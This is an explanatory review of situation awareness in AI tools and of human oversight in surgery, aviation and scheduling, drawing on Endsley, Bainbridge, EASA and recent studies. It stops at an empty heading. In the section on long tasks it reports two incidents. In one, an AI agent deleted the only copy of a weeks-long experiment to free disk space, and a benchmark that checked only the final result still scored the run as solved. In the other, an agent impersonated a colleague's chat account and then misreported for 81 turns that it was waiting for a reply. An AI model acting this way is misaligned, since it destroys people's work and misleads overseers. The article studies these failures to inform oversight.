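# Situation awareness in AI tools and the effectiveness of human oversight in surgery, aviation and operations

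## What situation awareness and human oversight mean

Surgeons, pilots and the people who run airlines, warehouses and factories use software that perceives, recommends or acts. It can mark anatomy on surgical video, help land or taxi an aircraft, assign crews to flights or decide how much stock to order. All of this software works from limited inputs, which may leave out a fact that should change the decision. The usual safeguard is a person who watches the software and can correct or stop it. This works only if the software takes in enough of the situation and the person catches what it misses.

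Some of these systems, called AI tools, use machine learning, which means engineers fit them to example data instead of writing out their rules. Autopilots, cockpit warning systems and many scheduling programs follow rules or equations that people wrote, and are usually called automation. Most of the evidence about human overseers comes from studies of automation, so it matters which kind of system a study used.

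### Three levels of situation awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quotes it in full. The definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, "the comprehension of their meaning", and "the projection of their status in the near future". For example, a pilot on approach perceives that the airspeed is falling, comprehends that the aircraft is too slow for its configuration, and projects that it will stall unless somebody adds power.

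*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* reproduces Endsley's list of the errors that can occur at each level of situation awareness. At the first level, data is unavailable, hard to detect or not monitored. At the second, a person has the data but fits it to the wrong mental model or relies too heavily on default values. At the third, a common error is to assume that the current trend will continue.

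Endsley has counted 47 studies in which measured situation awareness predicted performance. Critics reply that her review included only positive and statistically significant results. They also argue that the concept can be circular, because an investigator can infer from a wrong action that the operator had lost awareness and then use that loss to explain the action. This objection is most serious for accident reports, since nobody measured the crew's awareness beforehand.

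One can apply the levels to a machine by asking what it senses, how it interprets this for the task, and what it predicts. For example, an AI tool that analyses video of a keyhole operation receives pixels from one camera, and may have no input for the patient's blood tests or for what the anaesthetist has just said. It turns the pixels into labels, such as the name of a duct, and its developers' choice of labels limits what it can distinguish. It may predict nothing. In people each level builds on the one below, but software can have one without the others. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists a system that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. This is a very narrow form of projection, and it requires no understanding of the flight's purpose.

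EASA therefore holds that AI-based systems have "situation representation", not situation awareness. In 2022, a National Academies committee observed that machine-learning systems generally performed only simple parts of a task, such as sorting images, and that projection would require models of cause and effect. General-purpose models have since taken on far more, so the first observation now applies mainly to single-purpose tools. As the committee also noted, people and AI systems still have different sensors and sources, so their pictures of the same situation can differ from the start.

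The person's awareness is incomplete too. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) point out in *The robotic PIANO* that a surgeon at the console of a surgical robot can gain a richer close-up view but lose cues from the room. Nurses, assistants and the anaesthetist have the information the surgeon is missing.

AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" for a separate subject, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses the term in this sense, and *AI Awareness* (2025) presents it alongside the older one.

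### Gallbladder removal and the critical view of safety

Several studies of AI in surgery use the same operation, gallbladder removal. Surgeons perform about 800,000 of these a year in the United States and 50,000 in the United Kingdom, according to *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*. In the standard keyhole version, the surgeon works through small cuts and watches a camera image on a screen.

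The gallbladder empties through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the common bile duct alone. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical accident, in which the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it. The patient may then need complex reconstruction and may die sooner. *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports bile duct injuries in 0.3 to 0.7% of keyhole operations and attributes more than 90% of them to misidentified anatomy. In Endsley's terms, this is often closer to a failure of comprehension than of perception, because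 the surgeon can see the duct on the screen but misidentifies it.

In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg introduced a check against that mistake, the critical view of safety. Before cutting, the surgeon should have met three conditions:

1. The hepatocystic triangle, the space between the liver, the cystic duct and the common bile duct, is completely clear of covering tissue.
2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver bed.
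3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

The check uses the gallbladder as the landmark because the vessels around it vary. Triantafyllou and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found a typical artery in about 86% of patients, a typical duct in about 89%, and a second cystic artery in about 7%. They also cite a pooled injury rate of 0.09% where surgeons achieved the view. That rate must be low partly because the view is easiest to achieve in patients whose anatomy is least inflamed.

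Surgeons cannot achieve the critical view of safety in roughly one gallbladder operation in ten. Kumar and colleagues followed 41 operations by one surgeon, who failed to achieve the view in six because of dense scar tissue and removed only part of the gallbladder instead. Failure was more common in patients who had raised liver enzymes in the blood or fluid around the gallbladder on imaging before the operation. Six failures are too few to establish any single predictor, but a tool that analyses only the operative video would lack this information. In a seventh patient, the surgeon achieved the view but still removed only part of the gallbladder because a stray bile duct drained into it near the neck, so a satisfactory score was not enough to decide what to do next.

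Surgeons can score the view on a six-point scale, live or from a recording, so researchers can have an AI tool score the same view and compare its score with theirs.

### Kinds of tool

How a person must deal with a tool's mistakes depends on what the tool produces. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. The table below uses similar distinctions to sort tools roughly into five kinds. The alarm, recommender and automatic taxiing examples come from EASA's list of uses for machine learning. The surgical overlay comes from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the ways people take part in automated decisions.

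| Kind of tool | What it puts out | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display or overlay | A picture or marking added to the person's view | Hidden anatomy drawn over the surgeon's view of the tissue | The person carries on |
| Alarm | A signal that something needs attention | Detection of debris on a runway | The hazard remains |
| Recommender | A proposed answer or action | A radio frequency suggested to a pilot | Nothing changes |
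| Optimiser | The best plan under a stated objective and constraints | A crew schedule or a stock order | The plan may take effect by default |
| Controller or agent | Actions, often many in a row | Automatic taxiing, or a software agent that places orders | The action goes ahead |

Many optimisers contain no machine learning. They search for the plan that best meets a set objective within given constraints, so a factor left out of both has no effect on the result. Alarms are silent most of the time, which can mean either that all is well or that the system has missed something. Real products also combine these types. For example, an AI tool that looks for bleeding on head scans may outline a suspect region (an overlay) and flag the scan as urgent (an alarm).

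### Operational design domains and levels of autonomy

A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions for which developers designed and tested it. EASA distinguishes between an "operational domain", which describes the conditions for the whole system, such as geography and weather, and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component inside it. The detailed version guides which data the developers collect for training and which data the operator should monitor in service. The limits can depend on one another. For example, a landing aid might be usable with a low sun only in clear air. EASA also asks applicants to describe both normal operation and degraded operation, in which the system does not perform as expected.

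Such a statement helps an overseer because leaving the domain is one of the clearest reasons to take over. But it covers only the conditions someone thought to list. For example, a domain that specifies runway markings, light and visibility has no entry for a recently closed runway unless an engineer added one.

Levels of autonomy instead describe how much of the work the machine does without a person. EASA has its own levels for aviation. For surgery, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applies a six-level scale to every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. At level 0 the robot has no autonomy, and at level 1 it assists while the surgeon stays in full control. At level 2 it performs limited subtasks; the Senhance system, for example, moves the camera by tracking the surgeon's eyes. At level 3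 it carries out a task under the surgeon's supervision, following a plan the surgeon has set. At level 4 it performs a procedure with minimal supervision, and at level 5 it operates without a surgeon. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of the robots in that review were at level 1. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) counts four at level 2, three at level 3 and none above.

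Researchers classify these machines differently. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine removes the tissue itself once the surgeon has approved the settings. Khanna and colleagues put machines that follow a surgeon's preset plan at level 3. Their example is AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue and cannot cut outside the contours that the surgeon draws beforehand.

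The dispute shows that a system's level is a poor guide to its situation awareness. A laser that runs a fixed programme can rank high while sensing very little. The experimental STAR robot, also at level 3, uses a neural network to follow moving tissue and plan its stitches. It has sewn tissue together in live pigs.

### Human oversight and its three arrangements

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risks call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign someone to the role and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to be in the room does not count.

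The best-known phrase for human involvement, "human in the loop", has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. People use the phrase loosely, partly because of these different origins, so three arrangements need separate names.

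A person *in the loop* must approve each decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that runs by default and intervenes only by exception; Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch. A small design change can turn one role into the other. If a computer carries out its plan only once the operator agrees, the operator is a gate. If it gives the operator ten seconds to object and then proceeds, the operator is a switch, and an inattentive operator now lets the plan go ahead instead of holding it up.

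A person *over the loop* sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results afterwards. This person can change how the system behaves later but cannot stop a decision it is making now. In an example adapted from Baum and Laux, one driver can hold all three positions in the same car. The driver confirms each lane change, overrides the route when it looks wrong, and chooses in advance how sensitive to make the emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to supervise.

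Usage still varies. The National Academies use "on the loop" for operations so fast that nobody expects a person to step in before an error, which is closer to what others call "over the loop". Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for corrective roles. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them and adds that a gate people routinely pass "supplies no oversight at all". Most writers, however, count the approver as an overseer, and much of the experimental evidence concerns approvers.

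A person's place in the loop also does not determine how independent their judgement is. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before comparing her view with the software's flags forms her own opinion. A surgeon working through an overlay sees the anatomy partly as the software has drawn it, and Baum and Laux class the resulting judgement as joint. If the overlay shows a duct in the wrong place, the surgeon would be checking for the error in a picture that already contains it.

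### What an overseer must do in time

To correct a wrong output, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, identify the problem, decide whether to step in, and act. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a repeating cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In their example, a radiologist spots a false finding in the software's output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and rewrites the report.

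To notice a problem, the overseer must receive the cue that reveals it, and the cue must stand out. To diagnose the problem, they need enough knowledge to interpret the cue correctly. To act, they need authority, skill and an intervention that still works at that moment. They must finish all three steps before the output causes harm, which may be a day away for a planner and seconds away for a pilot.

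Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring part as signal detection, which means picking out a real signal from noise. Two numbers then describe an overseer. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Neither means much alone, because someone who rejects every output has a perfect hit rate but makes the tool useless.

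Two well-known problems lower the hit rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor makes the first error by accepting a false report of bleeding that the scan plainly contradicts, and the second by overlooking a real bleed because no flag appeared. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people take over more slowly or less well after monitoring a task instead of doing it. They have lost track of what is happening, and with long disuse may also lose skill. Automation bias can affect someone who is busy and approving every case, whereas the out-of-the-loop problem comes from having had too little to do. It appears when the system hands back control, often in the conditions the system handles worst. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this predicament in 1983.

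## Theoretical reasons why AI tools miss context

An AI tool can miss an important fact for at least six reasons. It may have no input for the fact, or an objective that gives the fact no weight. Conditions may have changed since its training, or it may have learned a shortcut that worked only in training. It may fail to detect that its information is insufficient. In a long task, small errors may build up until its record of the situation is wrong. These problems have different remedies, and a simple scheduling example helps distinguish them.

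### An operating schedule that is optimal and an hour too long

Suppose a hospital uses software to schedule operations in a theatre that is available for 480 minutes a day. The software allows 90 minutes for each operation and aims to fit in as many as possible without running over. It books five, using 450 minutes of the schedule. A sixth would not fit, so the plan is optimal by that objective.

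A nurse knows that one of the five patients has adhesions, bands of scar tissue that stick organs together, and that this operation will take 180 minutes. The other four will take 90 minutes each, so the true total is 540 minutes. The theatre will run an hour late unless somebody cancels a patient.

The software calculates correctly but has no input for adhesions. In Endsley's terms, this is a failure of perception, the first level of situation awareness.

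It could add an input. If staff enter 180 minutes for that patient, the software will book three others the same day, for a total of 450 minutes, and move the fifth patient to another day. This solves the problem of adhesions, but the next overrun may have a different cause, such as a missing interpreter.

A buffer of unbooked time would cover delays from any cause. But to absorb an extra 90 minutes, the hospital could book no more than 390 minutes, which is enough for only four operations. It would lose one operation every day, even when no patient has adhesions.

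The software could also prompt staff, before the plan takes effect, to flag any patient who will need longer than usual. This takes a minute and can reveal causes that no engineer listed. It works only if the prompt reaches the nurse who knows and she has time to answer.

### Objectives that leave something out

Software can have the relevant fact and still give it no weight. Suppose staff have entered the 180 minutes, but the hospital lets the theatre run up to an hour late and sets no penalty for overtime. The optimal plan is then again five operations in 540 minutes. This is a failure of comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, because the software has the right durations but its objective leaves out how a late finish affects the staff and the last patient.

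*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case. An AI agent was building a software project when the disk filled up, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The deleted files included the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because it checked only the final result. This agent also lacked a fact, since it had not established what the directory contained, but finding out would not have raised its score.

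### Changed conditions and learned shortcuts

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and its estimates are less reliable for cases unlike them. If the 90-minute estimate came from a hospital with mostly young patients, a hospital with older patients might overrun every day, even if no case was unusual. Engineers call this mismatch between training examples and new cases *distribution shift*.

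In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings describes a March 2023 crash in which a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, a faulty model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model also rejected readings from the car's laser sensor, which had detected the bus correctly, so the failure was one of comprehension rather than perception. Endsley lists a similar human error, in which a person fits good data to the wrong mental model.

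Surgical software can fail in a similar way when its designers' assumptions do not hold. Some systems align a three-dimensional model of an organ, made before the operation, with the camera's partial view, but surgeons deform tissue whenever they pull on it. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods, which treat the organ as rigid, work well when it keeps its shape but lose accuracy when the tissue deforms more.

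One defence is to write a detailed operational design domain, which describes the conditions the system is designed to work in, and check the training data against it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this and applies it to a collision-avoidance system. It asks developers to state the range and distribution of each condition. The distribution matters because two hospitals may both treat patients aged 20 to 90, but only one may have mostly patients under 40. Developers should also define what the component does with data from outside the domain.

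A shortcut is a different problem, because the model's rule was wrong from the start. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions. Suppose a hospital's fastest surgeon always operated on Tuesdays. A model predicting how long operations take could learn that Tuesday operations are short and ignore who performs them. It would pass any test that used the same records, then fail when the rota changed.

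This is best classed as a failure of perception, because the model responds to the wrong element of the situation even though the relevant one is in its data. To expose the shortcut, testers need cases where it and the real cause don't occur together, such as Tuesdays with a different surgeon. Geirhos and colleagues point out that psychologists and educators have seen similar problems in animals and students, so people can learn shortcuts too.

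### Calibration and abstention

A model that lacks a fact would be safer if it could signal the gap. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 90% of the operations it gives a 90% chance of finishing on time do so. *Abstention* means giving no answer when the model's confidence is too low, and usually passing the case to a person.

Calibration alone does not make up for a missing input. Suppose one patient in ten has adhesions and needs a 180-minute operation. A model that gives every patient a 10% chance of a long operation is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot identify which patients have adhesions. Letting the model abstain does not help much either, because it has the same inputs for every patient and must abstain on all of them or none.

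The probability is still useful to a planner. If each of five patients has a 10% chance of adhesions, the chance that at least one has them is about 41%, so a plan with 30 spare minutes is risky. A single estimate of 90 minutes does not show this risk. This is a failure of projection, the third level of situation awareness, because the forecast lacks a realistic range.

Cummings argued in 2023 that language models could not assess whether their estimates were good enough when information was missing. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* describes an October 2025 workshop on the same concern, overconfidence, in self-driving trucks, drones and robots. Penza and colleagues want surgical robots to identify when the available information cannot support reliable guidance.

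Even a model that recognises such a situation needs a safe action to take. Cummings explains that developers design self-driving cars to stop when the software cannot resolve uncertainty, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the other car hit it.

Many AI systems can also abstain at the same time. In the Physics Today interview *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), Cummings recalls a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's driverless cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. Surgeons and pilots often cannot stop and wait. A surgeon, for example, cannot pause an operation indefinitely when the software has no answer.

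### Errors that build up over a long task

An agent takes many steps, and each one depends on those before it. If every step is right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

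task length ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will fail more than half the time on a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be about 690 steps long before this happens, so a small gain in accuracy allows a task ten times as long. This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake, neither of which is generally true.

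Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason in text before answering largely avoided this effect. In a related test, a version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. This weakness has therefore become much less serious.

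Errors can spread because later steps reuse earlier results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) gives the example of a wrong ID or a missing filter early in a data analysis. Every later calculation may be consistent with that mistake, so the final answer looks sound.

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Software-engineering agents often recovered without recognising their mistake, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. A theatre schedule gives no such feedback until the day of the operations, when the plan is hard to change.

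*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an extreme case in a simulated company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This is a failure of projection, in which the agent kept predicting an answer because its record of what had happened was wrong.

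### The frame problem

Most of these remedies require someone to decide in advance what could matter. Philosophers and AI researchers have long discussed a version of this difficulty, called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* separates a narrow form, which researchers have more or less solved, from a wider one that philosophers still debate.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the narrow form of the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs statements of both what each action changes and what it leaves the same. For example, it needs a statement that painting an object does not move it. Listing all of these takes nearly one statement for every pairing of an action with a property. Researchers instead found ways to let the program treat things as unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise.

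The wider problem is how to determine which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot's record of where the spoon is is now wrong. Relevance also depends on the task, so a fixed list of relevant facts does not solve the problem. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is clear.

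The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant. One reply is that a machine need not be perfect, because people also overlook consequences. Fodor answered that this reply does not explain where the machine should stop looking.

The frame problem arose in programs that store facts as sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether it applies to neural networks. But language models make related mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how they reason about actions, found that they can lose track of objects, overlook the indirect effects of an action, and ignore stated preconditions.

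### Cummings's argument about top-down reasoning

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) bases its doubts about machine learning in safety-critical work on the difference between bottom-up and top-down reasoning. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory or sensor data. Top-down reasoning fills the gaps using knowledge and expectations, as when a driver sees a lane marking half covered by snow and infers where the rest of it runs.

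Cummings arranges human behaviour in four levels, each involving more uncertainty than the last. Keeping a car in its lane is a *skill*, and stopping at a stop sign follows a *rule*. Recognising a stop sign behind a branch takes *knowledge*. Deciding what to do when several signs conflict takes *expertise*, which includes judgement and intuition. According to her, machine learning does well at skills if the sensors are reliable, but it lacks the top-down reasoning that the higher levels require.

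One of her examples is a 2017 crash in Las Vegas, in which a truck backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to back up, as most human drivers would, but the shuttle could not drive in reverse and had no rule for the situation.

Engineers often respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts that they can ever collect enough, because each new sensor or condition requires more. She also rejects combining neural networks with hand-written rules, since neither handles great uncertainty. She concludes that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

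Her diagnosis does not fit every case. In the bus crash she described two years later, the software discarded accurate sensor data in favour of an expectation about how long buses are. That looks more like bad top-down reasoning than a lack of it. Her remedy is also uncertain. She cites fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and an Uber test car, in which the person who was supposed to be supervising was not paying attention.

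In the 2026 interview, Cummings remained strongly opposed to generative AI in weapons and nuclear reactors, mainly because a language model can give different answers to the same question. This inconsistency is a separate fault from missing context, since a scheduler can answer consistently and still lack the same fact every time.

### What large multimodal models change

Cummings wrote in 2021 mainly about systems that label images. Large multimodal models accept text, images and often sound, and their developers train them on far broader material. Given the patient's notes, such a model might find a remark about scar tissue from an operation ten years earlier, even if the scheduling software had no field for adhesions. It could also often infer what lies behind a branch or under snow.

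EASA expects AI-based systems to combine more data than their users can, and to do it faster. It suggests that the resulting picture of the situation could be "significantly more detailed, reactive and thorough" than a person's. In surgery, Penza and colleagues recommend combining the operative video with earlier scans and data on the robot's movements.

This largely removes the missing-input problem for facts recorded where the model can access them, but not for facts that only the nurse knows. The model could prompt her for these, and a standing question about unusual patients is easy to add. A more specific question requires the model to detect that something is missing, which Cummings doubts it can do. If it prompts staff about everything that might matter, they will soon stop answering carefully.

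A model may also have a fact and not use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, and a language model annotated them, so the figures do not measure how often agents overlook evidence in general. But they do show that failures of comprehension can persist when agents have a wider range of inputs.

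Broader training makes unfamiliar conditions rarer and should weaken some shortcuts. But it also makes both problems harder to rule out, because a hospital or airline usually cannot inspect a general-purpose model's training data. Errors still build up in models that reason before they answer, though less than in earlier models.

More context does not fix an incomplete objective. A model that reads every note will still plan an hour of overtime if it is told only to maximize the number of operations. It might warn about the late finish without being asked, but a hospital could not count on that.

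Replacing an optimiser with a language model also creates a new risk. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that a language model produces a plausible continuation of a prompt, whereas a schedule has to satisfy its constraints. A language model might therefore put 540 minutes of surgery into a 480-minute day, which an optimiser given the correct durations and a firm limit will not do. It would be safer for the language model to find the durations by reading the notes and questioning the staff, and for an optimiser to build the schedule from them.

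### The dispute over the word "awareness"

EASA uses the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI. It defines the term as collecting and processing data about the environment, the system and the user to project a future state. This covers much of the work in Endsley's three levels, so EASA objects only to calling that work "awareness" when software does it. Its guidance is inconsistent, however, because it also mentions an AI-based system's "individual situation awareness" and suggests that the system could have "a greater awareness" of a fast-changing situation than its user.

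Other organisations deliberately apply the word "awareness" to machines. A European research call on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, is for "artificial situational awareness" in air traffic control, meaning software that describes the traffic, predicts conflicts and explains its reasoning. Penza and colleagues attribute surgical awareness to both the surgeon and the robot. Cummings, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that neither language models nor driving software can "understand" a situation or the unobserved factors that a person would consider.

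The choice of word makes little difference to testing, because researchers can measure what a system detects, how it interprets this and what it predicts whichever word they use. The word may matter more to the overseer. An aware colleague will often mention something odd that nobody asked them to look for, and a user who hears that a tool is "aware" may expect the same from it. EASA warns that human-like speech can similarly make users too confident in a system's abilities.

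EASA (2026) released for comment a new issue of its guidance that extends to operations in which the user is remote or absent. In those operations, there may be nobody on the spot to notice what the machine's representation leaves out.

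## What human oversight is expected to do, in theory and in law

When a tool lacks a fact that matters, its overseer has to supply the fact or stop the tool. Long before machine learning was common, psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably. An overseer can also make a good system worse by rejecting too many of its right answers. European law nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including some surgical AI, and the EU's aviation regulator has proposed its own requirements.

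### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. She was writing mainly about automatic control in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

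Taking over requires practice, which someone who only monitors does not get. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, a skilled operator can become an inexperienced one again. When an operator has to take over, something is also probably wrong with the process, so the task demands more skill than usual.

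The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time for that preparation.

Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot spend more than about half an hour watching a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

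Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the person checking the computer has "an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it is making them well. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

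The task is easier when the person has information the computer lacks. The nurse in the operating-theatre example could not calculate a better schedule than the software, but she can reject the one it produces because she knows about the patient's adhesions.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until nobody can contain it. Because the most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, they may need the most spending on training. Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not estimate how often operators fail.

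### Endsley's restatement for AI

Forty years later, Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that AI has all these problems and adds new ones. She starts from what she calls the automation conundrum: as automation covers more functions and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to know what is happening and less able to take over.

Endsley also cites the "lumberjack effect", described by the psychologist Chris Wickens, in which automation improves results in routine situations but can lead to more catastrophic results when something unusual happens. Whether more automation is better or worse overall therefore depends on how often unusual situations occur and how bad they are.

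The first of Endsley's five ironies is that AI is still not very intelligent. It is now the most outdated of the five, since she based it on the systems of early 2023 and described ChatGPT as only able to rephrase information it already held. The other four concern the people who use AI, and she expects these problems to get worse as AI improves.

People find it hard to learn how a machine-learning system behaves, because it has no readable rules and may change when its developers retrain it. People normally compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention when they feel they are losing track, but they are bad at judging when this is happening. Endsley's review of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% thought the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved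 their situation awareness, and 45% said it made them more complacent.

The remaining two ironies concern trust. Users cannot easily find out where a system had little training data, and its fluent language makes its reliability harder to judge. Endsley adds that people tend to start from a recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, rather than form an independent opinion, so they can repeat the system's errors.

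Organisations often treat a human check as a second opinion. Suppose a tool and its overseer would each miss one problem in ten on their own. If their misses are independent, only one problem in a hundred gets past both, but if the overseer always follows the tool, one in ten does.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework, developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, describes three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person finds bad outputs and overrides them. In *synergy*, the person also accepts the good outputs, and does this well enough that the person and system together can outperform either alone.

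The framework requires a timely cue, an overseer with the knowledge to interpret it and the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that still works. The absence of any one of these can be enough to make oversight fail. For example, a planner may spot a mistake in a crew schedule but not have permission to change it.

The framework also separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system. A radiologist corrects one report, while a developer who follows the errors over several months can retrain the model. Officials who enforce rules and contracts are a further layer. In the theatre example, the nurse can fix only one day's plan, and someone responsible for the software has to add the input for adhesions.

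Workplaces can undermine human oversight. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and organisations that blame overseers for failures they could not have prevented. The researchers tested a template based on the framework in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The trials tested whether the template was usable, not whether it reduced errors.

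### The objection to "in the loop"

Many organisations describe their oversight without such detail. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without naming any mechanism that would provide it. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

They argue that the phrase mixes up two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" sends you information and usually expects you to do nothing with it. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine. Someone who receives a copy of every automated decision is in the first kind of loop, but a reader may assume they are in the second.

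Wilson and colleagues conclude that loops of any kind are a poor metaphor for decision systems, because a decision does not normally return to the sources of its information. This criticism is fair for recommenders and many optimisers, but weaker for autopilots and surgical robots, where a person at the controls receives sensor data and sends back commands.

Organisations also have a legal incentive to use the phrase loosely. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid them by adding a person in name only. Wilson and colleagues want descriptions of oversight to specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies take for granted that people can oversee algorithms.

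FOR-DEC AI is a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, as promising that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That establishes who decides, but whether the pilot would recognise a bad option depends on the information available and the time to consider it. Kairós does at least intend the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning.

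### The break-even condition

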